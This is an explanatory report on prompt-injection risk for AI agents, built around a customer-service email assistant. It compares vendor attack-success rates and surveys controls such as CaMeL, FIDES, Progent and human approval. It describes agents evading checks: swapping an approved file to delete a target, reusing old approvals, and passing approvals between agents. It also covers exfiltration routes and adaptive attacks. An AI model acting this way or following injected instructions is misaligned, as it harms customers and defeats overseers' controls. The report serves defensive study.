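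An organisation also needs to know which attacks a rate covers. Anthropic charted indirect injections separately from a set that also included direct injections and jailbreaks, and The Decoder does not specify which chart its figures describe. The difference could be large. In February 2026, after correcting grading errors, Anthropic reported a rate of 16.5% for Opus 4.5 for 100 attempts with indirect injections alone.

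### One model, several attack rates

Attacks on Claude Opus 4.6, released that month, had a success rate of 0% in one of Anthropic's tests and 78.6% in another. The first test used programming tasks, and no attack succeeded within 200 attempts, even without safeguards. In the second, the model operated a computer using the screen, mouse and keyboard. With extended reasoning on and safeguards off, attackers succeeded in 17.8% of single attempts, and in 78.6% of scenarios they succeeded at least once within 200 attempts. Safeguards reduced those figures to 9.7% and 57.1%.

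The two settings were tested with different attackers, although VentureBeat presented this as the result of moving the same attack from one to the other. Opus 4.5 had already reached a 0% attack success rate in the screen-control test, so Gray Swan supplied a stronger attacker for that test only. Against the older attacker, Opus 4.6 also scored 0% at screen control with extended reasoning on. With it off, the attacker succeeded in 7.14% of scenarios within 200 attempts. Screen control still seems to have been the weaker setting, but much of the contrast came from the stronger attacker.

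Gray Swan later built a stronger attacker for programming tasks too. In Anthropic's September results, it raised the success rate per attempt from 2.68% to 90.93% against Opus 5, and from 9.26% to 56.87% against Fable 5.1. A buyer choosing the model with the lower rate would have picked Opus 5 under the old attacker and Fable 5.1 under the new one. Anthropic considers the new attacker unrealistically strong, because it trained on the same 40 scenarios it then attacked. Even so, both rates depend on the attacker as well as the model.

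The figure for Fable 5.1 partly reflects the behaviour of an older model, Opus 4.8. Fable 5.1's cyber-security filter passed about 64% of requests in this test to Opus 4.8, and every successful attack went through that model. None succeeded in the 2,826 requests that Fable 5.1 answered itself. A customer whose work rarely triggers the filter could therefore see a very different rate.

Safeguards had an even larger effect on Opus 4.8 itself, which Anthropic released in May 2026. VentureBeat reports that in the company's browser test, 31.5% of attempts succeeded without safeguards and 0.5% with them. The lower figure applies to Anthropic's own products, Claude in Chrome and Claude Cowork, but not to assistants that customers build through its programming interface. If the browser rates held for email, 50 attacks a year would produce about 16 successes a year without safeguards and one every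 four years with them.

Suppliers also adjust safeguards for their customers' convenience. When Anthropic updated its browser safeguards for Opus 4.6, false alarms in real use fell to a fifteenth of their previous level. In testing, attacks succeeded in three of 389 scenarios, up from one. That difference could easily be chance, and most customers would probably accept the trade-off. But Anthropic decided how to balance false alarms against missed attacks, and a bank might have chosen differently from a shop. Forrester's *How Fable 5 And Mythos 5 Change AI Security* describes such safeguards as a control that customers depend on but do not operate.

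A model's score can change even on the same benchmark. Anthropic reported a 2.0% attack success rate within 15 attempts against Opus 5 in July, but 4.8% in September. Gray Swan had added scenarios and attacks between the two reports, and the September figure also included requests that a filter had passed to an older model. A contract that requires "under 3% on the Gray Swan benchmark" would be ambiguous without a version and a date.

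### What suppliers publish and what a buyer should ask for

Suppliers measure different things, so a buyer cannot rank them by their published figures. VentureBeat compared four suppliers in spring 2026, and some have published more figures since. *GPT-6 Sol Scores 97.13% on Indirect Injection Defense* (Cross, 2026) reports OpenAI's October results. Anthropic still includes a section on prompt injection in its system cards, most recently for Fable 5.2 in November (Mowshowitz, 2026, *Fable and Mythos 5.2*).

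| Supplier | What it published | Form of the result | What a buyer still lacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, September 2026 | Tests of tool use, programming, screen control and browsing | Success rates for different numbers of attempts, most with and without safeguards | A rate for the buyer's own set-up |
| OpenAI, October 2026 | Direct and indirect injection against GPT-6 Sol | Robustness scores of 99.99% and 97.13% | Rates for each kind of product and for repeated attempts |
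| Google, spring 2026 | A statement that Gemini 3 resists injection better | No absolute rate in the model's safety documents | A rate for any product |
| Meta, spring 2026 | Tests of its LlamaFirewall safeguards on 97 public tasks | Attack success cut from 17.6% to 1.75% | A rate for a particular model in a finished product |

The comparison is now unfair to Google in one respect, because Kurakin and colleagues at Google DeepMind have since published detailed results for Gemini models under repeated attack. But they switched off the defences outside the model, so customers still cannot learn a Google product's attack rate from the study.

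A robustness score can make a large rise in successful attacks look small. OpenAI reported scores of 0.998 for GPT-5.4-thinking and 0.963 for GPT-5.5 on attacks it already knew, which means the share of attacks that succeeded rose more than eighteenfold, from 0.2% to 3.7%.

VentureBeat argues that Anthropic's 31.5% result looks bad but counts in its favour, because the other suppliers gave buyers nothing comparable. This is right about openness, since a buyer who marks suppliers down for publishing bad results gives them a reason to publish fewer. But Anthropic chooses which of its own tests to run and report, so its figures do not replace a test by the customer.

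VentureBeat's advice and the differences between these tests suggest that a buyer should ask each supplier for:

- the attack success rate for the kind of product the buyer will use, such as an email tool, a browser or a programming agent;
- the rate with and without safeguards, and written confirmation of which safeguards the buyer's version includes;
- results for one attempt and for many, with the number of scenarios behind each percentage;
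- a description of the attacker, including whether it could revise its attacks and whether someone outside the company ran the test;
- the definition of success, since following a harmless instruction is different from sending out data;
- the false alarm rate at the same setting;
- the exact model version, and the name of any other model that may answer in its place;
- notice of changes to the model or its safeguards, and permission to run tests of the buyer's own.

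If a supplier has no attack rate for the relevant product type, VentureBeat recommends treating that product as untested. A small customer may not get answers to most of these questions, but it can still consider the missing answers when deciding what data to connect.

### The email assistant in pounds

The simplest estimate of yearly loss multiplies the number of attacks in a year by the success rate, the number of records exposed per success, and the cost per record. With 50 attacks a year and a 2% success rate, the company should expect one success a year on average. If the attacks are independent, there is a 64% chance of at least one success in a year and a 26% chance of two or more.

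Suppose the assistant can reach all 100,000 customer records. At £5 a record, one successful attack costs £500,000. The company could buy a better model or detector that halves the success rate, or it could restrict the assistant to the records of the 500 customers with an open delivery problem.

| Set-up | Success rate | Records within reach | Chance of at least one success a year | Cost of one success | Expected yearly loss |
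|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 2% | 100,000 | 64% | £500,000 | £500,000 |
| Half the success rate | 1% | 100,000 | 39% | £500,000 | £250,000 |
| Narrower access | 2% | 500 | 64% | £2,500 | £2,500 |
| Both | 1% | 500 | 39% | £2,500 | £1,250 |

Narrower access reduces the expected loss 200-fold, while the better model or detector halves it. To match that reduction through robustness alone, the company would have to cut the attack success rate from 2% to 0.01%, and demonstrating that rate would take about 30,000 test attacks with no successes. Access is also easier to verify, because someone can count the records the assistant's account can open.

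The advantage of narrow access is smaller if a breach has fixed costs. Suppose investigating any leak costs £10,000, however few records it involves. A successful attack then costs £510,000 with full access and £12,500 with narrow access, a ratio of about 41 to 1. With narrow access, halving the success rate would save £6,250 a year instead of £1,250. Robustness is still worth paying for once access is narrow, because each successful attack also takes up staff time and damages trust.

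The limit of 500 has to apply to the total number of records an attacker can obtain. If the assistant could open a different 500 records for each message, 200 successful emails could expose the whole database. The company therefore needs a limit on records per day as well as per message.

Narrowing the assistant's access also costs money. According to VentureBeat, the computer security writer Bruce Schneier describes a "trilemma" in which companies can optimise AI agents for speed, intelligence or security, but not all three. If the assistant can no longer answer a tenth of the messages, and employees spend £40,000 worth of time on them each year, that is still much less than an expected loss of £500,000. Narrowing access further, from 500 records to the sender's own, saves less than £2,500 a year in this calculation and might cost more than that in extra work. The company does it anyway,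 because its board has ruled out showing one customer's data to another. A risk appetite can include absolute rules like this one as well as trade-offs measured in money, and an expected loss can help only with the trade-offs.

All these figures are based on the assumption that a successful attack leads to a leak, but many tests also count harmless actions as successes. PromptArmor's benchmark suits this calculation better because it checks for consequences such as data theft and ransomware.

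### What the calculation leaves out

The figure of 50 attacks a year is the weakest part of the example. A company can count only the injections it detects, and last year's count may not predict this year's if criminals adopt a new tool. If the true number were 500, the expected loss would rise from £500,000 to £5 million with full access, but only from £2,500 to £25,000 with narrow access. Uncertainty about the number of attacks is therefore a further reason to limit access, which reduces the cost of each successful attack however many there are.

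The attack success rate is not stable either. Attackers repeat what works, so the rate may be 2% for their first attempts and 30% for their next ones. A database of 100,000 customers may also attract people willing to spend weeks on an attack, while records of 500 delivery problems probably would not. Access can therefore affect both the number and the quality of attacks, although the calculation treats all three as separate.

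One attack can also hit many users at once. Anthropic gives the example of an email sent to a thousand inboxes. Suppose each agent has a 2% chance of failing. If the failures are independent, about 20 agents will fail. If all the agents use the same model and fail together, there is a 98% chance that none fails and a 2% chance that all thousand do. The average is 20 in both cases, but a company prepared for 20 failures may be unable to handle a thousand at once. The same problem affects suppliers and insurers, whose customers may all depend on one model.

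Averages can hide rare large losses. An expected yearly loss of £500,000 could mean one £500,000 breach a year, or a 1% chance of losing £50 million. A company with £5 million in reserve would survive the first but not a £50 million loss. It should therefore set a separate limit on the largest loss it could suffer, however unlikely that loss is. For the same reason, it should not rely on an average from other companies. Cross cites an IBM estimate that a breach through prompt injection costs $5.89 million on average, but this is little help in estimating the cost of a breach for an assistant that can reach 500 delivery records.

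### When to refuse the use

Sometimes the calculation is enough to reject an assistant. If the assistant saves £100,000 a year in staff time but has an expected loss of £500,000, and the company cannot narrow its access without losing most of the saving, a finer analysis is unnecessary because the invented inputs could be wrong by a factor of two or three without changing the answer.

Other cases call for refusal even when the expected loss is small. Suppose a few of the company's customers are hiding from violent former partners. At £5 a record, disclosing one of their addresses barely changes the estimated loss, but it could lead to the death of someone who had no say in accepting the risk. If the company would tolerate only a 1 in 10,000 chance of such a leak each year and faced 50 attacks a year, the attack success rate could be no higher than about two in a million. Demonstrating that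 would take around 1.5 million test attempts without a success, and the result would still cover only the kinds of attack the testers had thought of.

One reasonable objection to refusing is that employees who answer mail by hand also send letters to the wrong address, and impostors deceive them too. The company should therefore compare the assistant's risk with the existing one. The assistant might well make fewer ordinary mistakes. But an employee is likely to disclose one address before a colleague notices, whereas a hijacked assistant could within minutes disclose every address it can access.

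The company can often deny the assistant one kind of access and still use it for other work. It could move the protected addresses to a system that the assistant cannot query and have employees handle those customers' mail. If the company cannot separate those records from the rest of its database, it should not connect the assistant to the database until it can.

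## How does a written rule become a technical control?

A written rule becomes a technical control when someone defines its terms precisely enough for ordinary software to test them, and puts the test where the AI agent cannot avoid it. Each step towards software makes enforcement more dependable but leaves out part of what the rule's author meant. In tests, such controls have stopped most injection attacks, including some adaptive ones, but agents often finished less of their legitimate work.

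### One rule, from policy text to log entry

The company with the email assistant has a policy that customer data leaves the company only with the data owner's consent. The data owner has given one standing consent, which allows the assistant to send customers details of their own orders, without payment details, to their registered address. Software cannot apply the policy as written because the wording does not specify which information counts as customer data, whether a reply to the customer counts as data leaving the company, or whether consent covers one message or all of them.

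The company therefore begins by sorting the fields in its database into data classes, such as delivery details, contact details, payment details and staff notes, and the data owner lists who may read each class. Some messages draw on several records. For these, *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025) gives the rule that only people who may read every source may read the result. If S₁ and S₂ are the sets of permitted readers of two records, the permitted readers of a text based on both are S₁ ∩ S₂, the people in both sets. A reply that mixes Anna's order with Ben's can then go to the service staff, but to neither customer.

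Data classes apply to whole fields, regardless of what someone types into them. A delivery note might ask the driver to leave a parcel with a neighbour who is at home after an operation. The database stores this as a delivery detail, although it is health information about someone who is not a customer. The company could bar the assistant from all free-text notes, but that would block the useful ones too. Labels can also be missing. Narisetty, Kore and colleagues (2026) warn in *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* that FIDES, the system Costa and colleagues built, treats data as trusted if someone forgot to label it.

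Next, a developer turns the data owner's consent into a condition that software can evaluate. In simplified form, it might look like this:

```
allow send_reply when
    recipient = registered address of the customer who wrote
    and recipient is a permitted reader of everything in the reply
    and the reply contains no payment details
otherwise block the reply
```

The condition is sometimes stricter than the data owner intended and sometimes looser. It blocks a reply to a customer who has lost access to an old mailbox and writes from a new one, though the data owner might have agreed to that after an identity check. But it allows a reply to a registered mailbox that a thief has taken over.

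Huang, Lambros and colleagues (2025) propose in *AAGATE* that a language model translate laws and company rules into Rego, a programming language for policies, so that auditors can trace each condition to its source. This would save developers work, but software would enforce a mistranslated condition as reliably as a correct one. Whether a person or a model wrote the condition, the data owner should therefore see the results of applying it to some real messages before it takes effect.

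When the model proposes a reply, the mail software checks the condition before sending anything. Narisetty and colleagues trace this arrangement to the reference monitor, a concept from a 1972 study for the US Air Force. A reference monitor must check every access, resist tampering, and be small enough for people to verify. The first requirement is easy to break by accident. If the assistant can also send calendar invitations and nobody has written a condition for them, an invitation can include the same customer data and bypass the mail check. Blocking every action that has no rule closes this gap, but causes some tasks to fail whenever the company adds a tool.

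The last step is a log entry. A useful entry records the time, the proposed action, the recipient, the data classes involved, the version of the condition, the result, and the consent the condition relies on. David C suggests that organisations may need to log the model's full input and output as well. The log then contains customer data, so the company has to decide who may read it.

The log entry shows that the reply met the condition, but not that the data owner would have approved of it. The log may also be incomplete. *Separation of Duties for Privileged LLM Agents* (Jing, 2026) found that a shared log lost 9.66% of its records when two programs wrote to it at once, and 31.32% when eight did. Making the programs take turns ended the losses but made each write about 4.5 times slower. Until a company has tested whether its own log loses records, a missing entry is weak evidence that nothing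 happened.

A log can also record a model's judgement as if it were a fact. Cheng, Cheng and Siu (2026), in *A Three-Pillar Governance Framework for Safe and Trustworthy AI Agents*, use the example of a customer-service email agent that needs approval once it has generated an email. In their sample log, a language model reads the activity records and concludes that the agent has generated one. Ordinary software could have established this. Cheng and colleagues propose fixed rules for clearly forbidden actions and a model's judgement for ambiguous ones. A company that follows this approach should log whether a rule or a model made each decision.

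### The same rule in the model's instructions

Although putting the data owner's rule in the system prompt would be much easier, it would not enforce the rule. The model would usually follow it, but nothing would prevent the model from producing a tool call that breaks it.

Jing tested such an instruction on Claude Opus 5, GPT-6 Astra and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash. The system prompt told each model to require explicit approval before any dangerous action. Each model judged 150 proposed computer operations five times. The models permitted the operation in 349 (78.1%) of the 447 readable decisions on openly dangerous operations, and GPT-6 Astra permitted it every time.

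Those figures exaggerate how often the models ignored the instruction. Jing counted a request for confirmation as permission, assuming that an agent working alone might approve its own request, but a model that stopped to ask had followed the instruction. The inconsistency between runs is harder to dismiss. Even with the models' randomness set to its minimum, five runs of the same case agreed only 48.7–71.3% of the time, depending on the model. A data owner therefore could not predict from one test how the assistant would handle the same message later.

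The instruction is still worth including because a model given the rule will propose fewer replies that the mail software has to block, so the assistant wastes less time. But the company should assess its risk as if the instruction were absent.

### Rights that fall to those of the least trusted source

David C relays a strict form of least privilege, in which a model has no more rights than the party whose text it processes. This resembles Biba's integrity model of 1977. As Narisetty and colleagues describe that model, a program that reads less trustworthy data drops to the level of that data, and a program may not change anything at a level above its own.

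The email assistant could start each session with the employee's rights. When it opens a stranger's message, the surrounding software would reduce the session's rights to the stranger's. A query for another customer's record would then fail, whatever the model writes. The rights would stay reduced until a new session begins with an empty context, because the stranger's text remains in the old context and can influence every later step.

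If the assistant looks up Ben's order and then opens Anna's message, reducing its rights does not remove Ben's details from the text the model has already read, so the model could still copy them into a reply. The software should therefore open one customer's message at the start of a session and fetch records only afterwards.

This design handles forwarded conversations poorly. If a customer forwards an exchange with a courier and an unknown third person, the session drops to the rights of the least trusted writer. If that writer has no rights, the assistant can do nothing useful and an employee has to answer.

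### Meta's Rule of Two as a first filter

Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) bars an unsupervised agent from combining untrusted input, access to sensitive systems or data, and the power to change things or communicate. One of its examples is much like the company's email assistant, and Meta describes three ways to make that assistant comply. It could read mail only from trusted senders, work without any sensitive data, or write only to trusted recipients unless a person has checked the draft.

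Only the last of these suits a customer-service mailbox. Even then, replying to registered addresses does not quite match what Meta intends, because a customer is a suitable recipient for their own data but not for anyone else's.

An agent may also move between configurations within a session. In Meta's example, it first searches the open web without access to private data. It then gains access to internal systems, but only after a one-way switch turns off its ability to communicate. An attacker who planted text on a web page may still influence the agent, but can no longer use it to send data out.

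A department head can apply the rule without understanding language models. But the rule counts properties without measuring them, so it treats an assistant that can open 500 records the same as one that can open 100,000. Meta presents the rule as a supplement to least privilege and notes that it does not cover lesser results of injection, such as false information in an answer. The rule is most useful when someone requests approval for a new agent, as a quick way to find the cases that need closer study.

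### Keeping the planner away from the mail

CaMeL, which Debenedetti and colleagues at Google and ETH Zurich published in 2025, separates the model that decides what to do from the model that reads untrusted text. According to *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* (2026), it implements a pattern that Willison proposed in 2023 and keeps untrusted data out of the planning model's context. In the email assistant, it would run roughly like this:

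1. A planning model receives the employee's request and the list of tools, but no mail. It writes a short program: open the message, find the order number, look up the order, send the status to the customer.
2. A special interpreter, which is ordinary software, carries out the program.
3. When the program needs something from the message, a second model reads it. This model has no tools and can only return a value, such as an order number.
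4. The interpreter attaches a tag to every value, recording where it came from and who may read it.
5. Before each tool call, the interpreter compares the tags with the company's policy.

An injected email can make the reading model return a false order number, but it cannot add a step to the program. If the false number belongs to Ben's order, the tag shows that Anna may not read the result, and the interpreter blocks the reply.

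CaMeL can still leak information. Narisetty and colleagues report that Debenedetti and colleagues found two working side channels, which reveal information through the system's behaviour instead of its messages. For example, an attacker might make the program fail only if a private record contains a certain word, then learn whether the word is there by watching whether the program fails. CaMeL also requires a company to rebuild its agent around the interpreter. It suits tasks that a company can plan in advance, but the next step often depends on what a customer's message says.

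FIDES deals with some of those tasks. Costa and colleagues give every piece of data an integrity label, trusted or untrusted, and a list of permitted readers. If the planning model read an untrusted email directly, everything it decided afterwards would count as untrusted. FIDES therefore stores the email in a variable and shows the planning model only the variable's name. When the planning model needs a fact from the email, it can have an isolated model answer a question in a fixed form, such as yes or no. A hostile email can still change the answer from "no" to "yes", but a single yes or no cannot contain an instruction.

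FIDES then applies two checks before a tool call. It allows an action with serious consequences only if the decision to take it came from trusted data. It allows an outgoing message only if every recipient is permitted to read its contents. The company can relax the first check for yes-or-no answers, since they give an attacker little influence.

The check on readers matches the data owner's rule almost exactly. It still works if an injection has misled the assistant, because it depends on where the data came from and who will receive it, not on what led the assistant to send it.

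### Progent's rules on tool calls

*Progent* (Shi, He et al., 2025) puts a checkpoint between the agent and its tools without changing the agent. Each rule in a Progent policy allows or forbids a named tool when the details of the call meet certain conditions. One rule might allow order searches only with Anna's customer number, and another might allow replies only to Anna's address. The checkpoint applies prohibitions first, then permissions, and blocks any call that matches no rule. By default, it explains the refusal in an error message so the agent can try another way to finish the task.

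Nobody could write such a list by hand for every request, so a language model writes it from the employee's instruction before the agent reads any outside text. The model may propose changes as the task proceeds. A new policy takes effect automatically only if it allows no tool call that the current policy forbids. A solver, a program that can settle such logical questions, compares the two. A policy that allows anything new needs approval, either from a person or through a setting the company has chosen in advance. In one of the tests, only 6% of the updates allowed anything new.

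An organisation can also set rules that apply to every task. If the data owner forbids access to payment details in such a rule, no policy written for a single task can restore it. Progent can therefore link a decision right to an enforced limit more directly than the other designs. A company can also add it to an agent it already uses.

However, Progent cannot fully enforce the data owner's rule, because it checks the name and details of a tool call but does not track where the words in a reply came from. If the model has already read Ben's address and writes it into a reply to Anna, Progent allows the call because the recipient is correct. The company can reduce this problem by applying the same kind of rule to database queries, so that Ben's record never reaches the model during Anna's session. Progent is easier to install than FIDES, which checks more but needs labels on the data and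 a different planning system.

### Dividing the work between separate roles

Under separation of duties, an old accounting principle, the person who requests a payment should not also approve it. Jing applies this principle to agents that run commands on a computer, using four roles. A planner proposes an action, a policy gate decides whether to allow it, an executor carries it out, and an auditor reviews the record. The gate uses fixed rules, so an agent cannot change its decisions by arguing.

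Dividing the roles was not enough by itself, because in Jing's first version the approval covered the description of an action but not the file that the executor would run. An agent could obtain approval and then replace the file before the executor ran it. In a test of seven variations on this attack, two deleted a file that Jing had set up as a target. Later versions take a digital fingerprint of the exact content at approval and check that it still matches before execution, which raised the share of blocked cases in the relevant part of the benchmark from 61.3% to 90.3%. Another fix made each approval valid only once, because an agent had been able to reuse an old one.

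The same mistakes are possible with email. If an employee or the data owner consents to an unusual disclosure, the consent should apply only to one exact message and one recipient. Otherwise the assistant could change the message after approval or send it again to someone else.

Companies sometimes divide duties between AI agents, with one drafting and another checking. Jing cites a warning that agents can defeat this separation by passing approvals to one another. If both agents read the same customer email, an injection in it may mislead both. A second agent may catch mistakes, but it does not replace a gate with fixed rules.

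### Controlling the ways out

Data can leave a company through the text of a reply, an attachment, a copied-in address, a link, an image that loads automatically, or a request to a website. Restricting only the recipient of an email leaves most of these routes open.

Huang and colleagues send all outside traffic through a single gateway. Network rules prevent every other part of the system from reaching the internet, so even a forgotten tool cannot bypass the gateway. The gateway can also issue a short-lived credential for each purpose, so an attacker who obtains one cannot use it for anything else. For agents that need web access, Meta suggests allowing only addresses returned by a trusted source, so that the agents cannot construct one containing a customer's details.

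Lists of approved destinations need care, as EchoLeak showed. Before adding a destination, someone should find out whether it forwards data, and to whom.

The email assistant needs no web access. Its mail software can remove links and remote images, block attachments and extra recipients, and count the records used each day. For routine questions, the company can use fixed replies. The model selects a reply such as "order on its way", and ordinary software fills in the date from the sender's record, so the model writes none of the text that leaves the company. This makes replies less personal, and an employee has to handle complaints that need an explanation.

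Even a narrow channel can leak information through repeated use. One yes-or-no answer reveals at most one bit, but 20 such answers can distinguish more than a million possibilities. It is therefore useful to limit the number of replies to one sender as well as the content of each reply.

### What the controls stopped and what they cost

Most tests of these designs use AgentDojo, a benchmark from 2024. It simulates office software, a bank, travel bookings and the workplace chat service Slack. An agent works on ordinary tasks using sources that contain text planted to divert it.

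| Control and study | Set-up | Attack success, without and with the control | Legitimate tasks completed, without and with it |
|---|---|---|---|
| FIDES, Costa and colleagues | GPT-4o, fixed attacks | 152 successes; none | 84%; 50% |
| CaMeL, as reported by Narisetty and colleagues | OpenAI's o3, fixed attacks | With it, none of the kinds its designers set out to stop | 84%; 77%, during attacks |
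| Progent, Shi and colleagues | GPT-4o, fixed attacks | 39.9%; 1.0% | About the same |
| Progent, Narisetty and colleagues | Qwen2.5-7B, fixed attacks | 25.8%; 4.2% | 45.2%; 27.1%, during attacks |
| Progent, Narisetty and colleagues | Qwen2.5-7B, adaptive attack | 2.6% with Progent | 25.8% with Progent, during attacks |
| Separation of duties, Jing | Prepared commands, no AgentDojo | 98.3%; 7.7% | 100%; 88.9% |

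The FIDES percentages are averages over AgentDojo's four settings. Costa and colleagues instead emphasise that FIDES completed 8 percentage points more tasks than a simple agent with similar checks. That is the right comparison for a company that has already decided to enforce such checks, but one moving from an unprotected agent would notice the fall from 84% to 50%. The loss may be smaller with current models, since OpenAI's o1 used FIDES's variables better than GPT-4o did.

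No attack on FIDES succeeded, but this result also depended on unusually good labels. Costa and colleagues marked a field as untrusted if any attack in the benchmark used it, so no attack could come through a wrongly trusted field. A company cannot label its data this way because it does not know which fields future attacks will use. The fixed checks were still decisive, since 21 attacks succeeded when the researchers turned off only those checks.

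Narisetty and colleagues at the security company LaunchSafe published their test of Progent in June 2026. They wanted to know whether it would fail under an adaptive attack, as twelve earlier defences had. They used a small open-weight model both as the agent and to write the policies, with eight user tasks in each of three settings, and ran the whole test three times. The adaptive attack tried to persuade the policy-writing model to permit a harmful action by presenting the action as a necessary step that someone had already authorised.

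Under the adaptive attack, the success rate fell from 4.2% to 2.6% instead of rising. Narisetty and colleagues suspect that the milder wording also made the agent less likely to obey, so the low figure may reflect a weak attack as much as a strong defence. The averages include office tasks, in which no attack worked even without Progent. For banking and Slack alone, the averages would be about 39% without Progent, 6% with it, and 4% with it under the adaptive attack. Progent also required about 15 times as many model calls per task, which could matter to a company that pays per call.

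*AutoDojo* (Ma, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports a broader test, which attacked ten defences on several models. The attacker did not know which defence it faced and learned only how often each injection had worked. Over six rounds, a language model diagnosed the failures and wrote a new version. Against GPT-4o-mini, these attacks succeeded 52.4% of the time without a defence and 7.7% of the time with Progent. Filters that look for suspicious text did worse than Progent, and one that had stopped every fixed attack let 28.0% of the adaptive ones through.

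CaMeL gave the best overall protection in AutoDojo but caused the largest loss of usefulness on four of five models. DRIFT, another system that restricts an agent's actions, reduced the tasks completed by Claude Haiku 4.5 from 70.2% to 45.6%. Progent reduced usefulness by at most 7 percentage points, far less than the 18 that Narisetty and colleagues measured. This is likely because Narisetty and colleagues used a small model to write the policies, although they also measured usefulness during attacks, while Ma and colleagues measured it without any. If a company uses a cheap model to write policies, those policies may block legitimate work.

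AutoDojo also shows that open-ended requests can make attacks more likely to succeed. On GPT-4o-mini without a defence, fixed attacks succeeded in 43.3% of cases when the user specified the whole task, and in 87.5% when the user left the action to outside content, as in "do everything on my to-do list". Progent and DRIFT kept the rate at or below 11% for both kinds of request, but often by allowing the agent only to read. "Deal with the morning's messages" is similarly open-ended. An instruction to answer questions about delivery dates is safer and gives the software a clearer basis for deciding which actions to allow.

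Jing's result concerns dangerous commands, so it is little evidence of whether an injection would produce them. Much of the protection came from a sandbox, an isolated environment that limits which files a program can change. Without it, 30.8% of the attacks succeeded, compared with 7.7% in a simulation of the sandbox. When Jing ran 66 of the commands against the real sandbox, 7.6% took effect, but results for individual commands often differed between the two tests. The real sandbox also allowed a deletion on another drive.

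The sandbox also caused the refusals of legitimate work, which affected six of 54 tasks. The gate allowed changes in a temporary folder but the sandbox blocked them, so the two controls were enforcing different versions of the same rule. A company with separate settings in its database, mail server and AI product can easily create the same problem.

None of these adaptive attackers was as strong as the swarm of cooperating agents that Kurakin and colleagues used against models without external defences. The evidence supports using controls outside the model, but it does not show how they would perform against an attacker that strong.

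### Where correct enforcement is not enough

An attacker can do harm using only permitted actions. A reply that promises an undeserved refund, for example, goes to the right customer, contains only that customer's data, and passes every check. Shi and colleagues exclude such cases from Progent's scope, along with attacks that steer an agent towards one seller's product among several valid choices. A jailbreak that produces only harmful text also passes, because there is no tool call for the software to block.

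Hiding untrusted text can also lead to poor decisions. In one of Costa and colleagues' tests, the user wanted the agent to change a password if it found a suspicious transaction. FIDES hid the transaction descriptions, which outsiders can write. The agent judged a payment by its large amount and changed the password without reading the description that might have explained it. This broke no rule, but the user might have expected the agent to read the description first.

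If a policy vaguely prohibits sending "sensitive" information, a developer has to choose what the software will count as sensitive. That decision belongs to the data owner, but probably neither of them notices that the developer has made it. The data owner could prevent this by deciding a few dozen difficult examples in advance. The developer can turn these into automatic tests and rerun them whenever the condition in the software changes.

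Policies written by a model need an outer limit set by people. *Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* (2026) notes that Progent's guarantees depend on correct and complete policies, and that hostile text in a tool's result could cause a policy update to loosen them. Progent detects such loosening by comparing the old and new policies, but this helps little if the company approves every change automatically. It is safer to let the model narrow the data owner's policy for each task but never widen it.

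Exceptions can gradually undo these controls. In Progent, a permission that applies to the whole organisation takes precedence over the narrower policy for a single task. If someone adds the two-week exception for a product recall for the whole organisation, it opens the affected accounts during every session, including those unrelated to the recall. A few more such exceptions could restore most of the access that the data owner originally refused.

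Software can enforce an end date if the developer writes it into the condition. The company could also compare its current policy with the one the data owner first approved, using the same kind of solver that Progent applies to changes within a task. The solver would find any action that the current policy allows but the original did not, and the data owner could decide whether to keep allowing it.

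The table applies these controls to the email assistant and lists what could still go wrong.

| Threat | Rule | Control outside the model | What can still go wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Injection: an email asks for another customer's order | The assistant uses only data the sender may see | Database accepts queries only for the sender's customer number; new session for each message | An impostor writes from a customer's mailbox |
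| Injection: an email tries to start an unrelated action | The assistant takes only actions the employee's task needs | List of permitted tool calls; software blocks everything else | Harm through a permitted action, such as a false promise |
| Injection: a misleading summary supports a refund claim | Staff do not approve refunds from a summary alone | Refund system checks the order record before payment | Staff rely on false summaries in other decisions |
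| Jailbreak: an employee tries to get records they may not see | The assistant gives employees no more access than their own accounts | Database checks the employee's rights as well as the sender's | The employee misuses records they may see |
| Jailbreak: an employee obtains harmful instructions | Staff use the assistant only for customer service | Fixed replies for routine questions; no free chat | Harmful text where the model still writes freely |
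| Exfiltration through a reply | Customer data leaves only with the data owner's consent | Check of recipient and permitted readers; daily limit on records | Private details in a field with the wrong label |
| Exfiltration through a link, image or web request | The assistant does not contact outside websites | Mail software removes links and images; gateway blocks web access | Someone later approves a site that forwards data |
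| Misuse of a special consent | Consent covers one message to one recipient | Fingerprint of the approved message; approval valid once | The data owner approves the wrong message |

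## Does asking a person to approve actions work?

Asking a person to approve every action gives weak protection against rare attacks, because people who see many harmless requests end up approving nearly everything. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes an experiment in which 1,053 paid testers caught only 13.6% of clearly dangerous commands. People do better when they see few requests and the screen shows what the action would do, but they still miss some attacks.

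### Why rules call for a person

Human approval appeals to people who write rules because it saves them from having to define in advance everything that is forbidden. The company with the email assistant could not list every unsuitable promise to a customer, but an employee can usually recognise one. Approval also leaves a record of who agreed to what. Cheng and colleagues propose that high-risk actions may need explicit human authorisation, while lower-risk ones run within set limits. They also propose logging every approval and override so the organisation can trace responsibility.

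An approval step is also easy to add, since a developer only has to pause the agent and display two buttons. An organisation can therefore easily satisfy a policy that requires approval without giving the employee the information needed to decide. The employee who clicks "approve" may then take the blame for an attack they had no way to recognise.

### What the reviewer needs to know

An employee who approves a reply needs to see its full text, recipient and attachments, taken from the tool call rather than the model's description of it. The screen should also show who started the task, which outside messages the model had read by then, and whose data the reply contains.

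The employee needs enough time to read all this, and the authority to refuse without a penalty for slowing the queue. In Cheng and colleagues' sample log, the approval request goes to the person who started the task. That person knows best what they wanted, but also has the most reason to want the task finished.

Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues (2026), in *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*, tested how much the information on the screen affects reviewers' judgements. Eighty volunteers each judged 12 actions, half of which broke a restriction set by the user. In one scenario, the user allows the agent to send an auditor only summary totals, but the agent asks to send a file that contains full invoice rows. The tool and the recipient are both permitted, so a reviewer can spot the problem only by knowing what is in the file. The volunteers were in four groups of 20, and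 each group saw a different screen.

| What the screen showed | Forbidden actions approved | Harmless actions approved | Median time per decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| A short description of the action | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 seconds |
| The exact details of the tool call | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 seconds |
| Those details, the user's restriction and a full log in time order | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 seconds |
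| The same facts, organised around the action's consequence | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 seconds |

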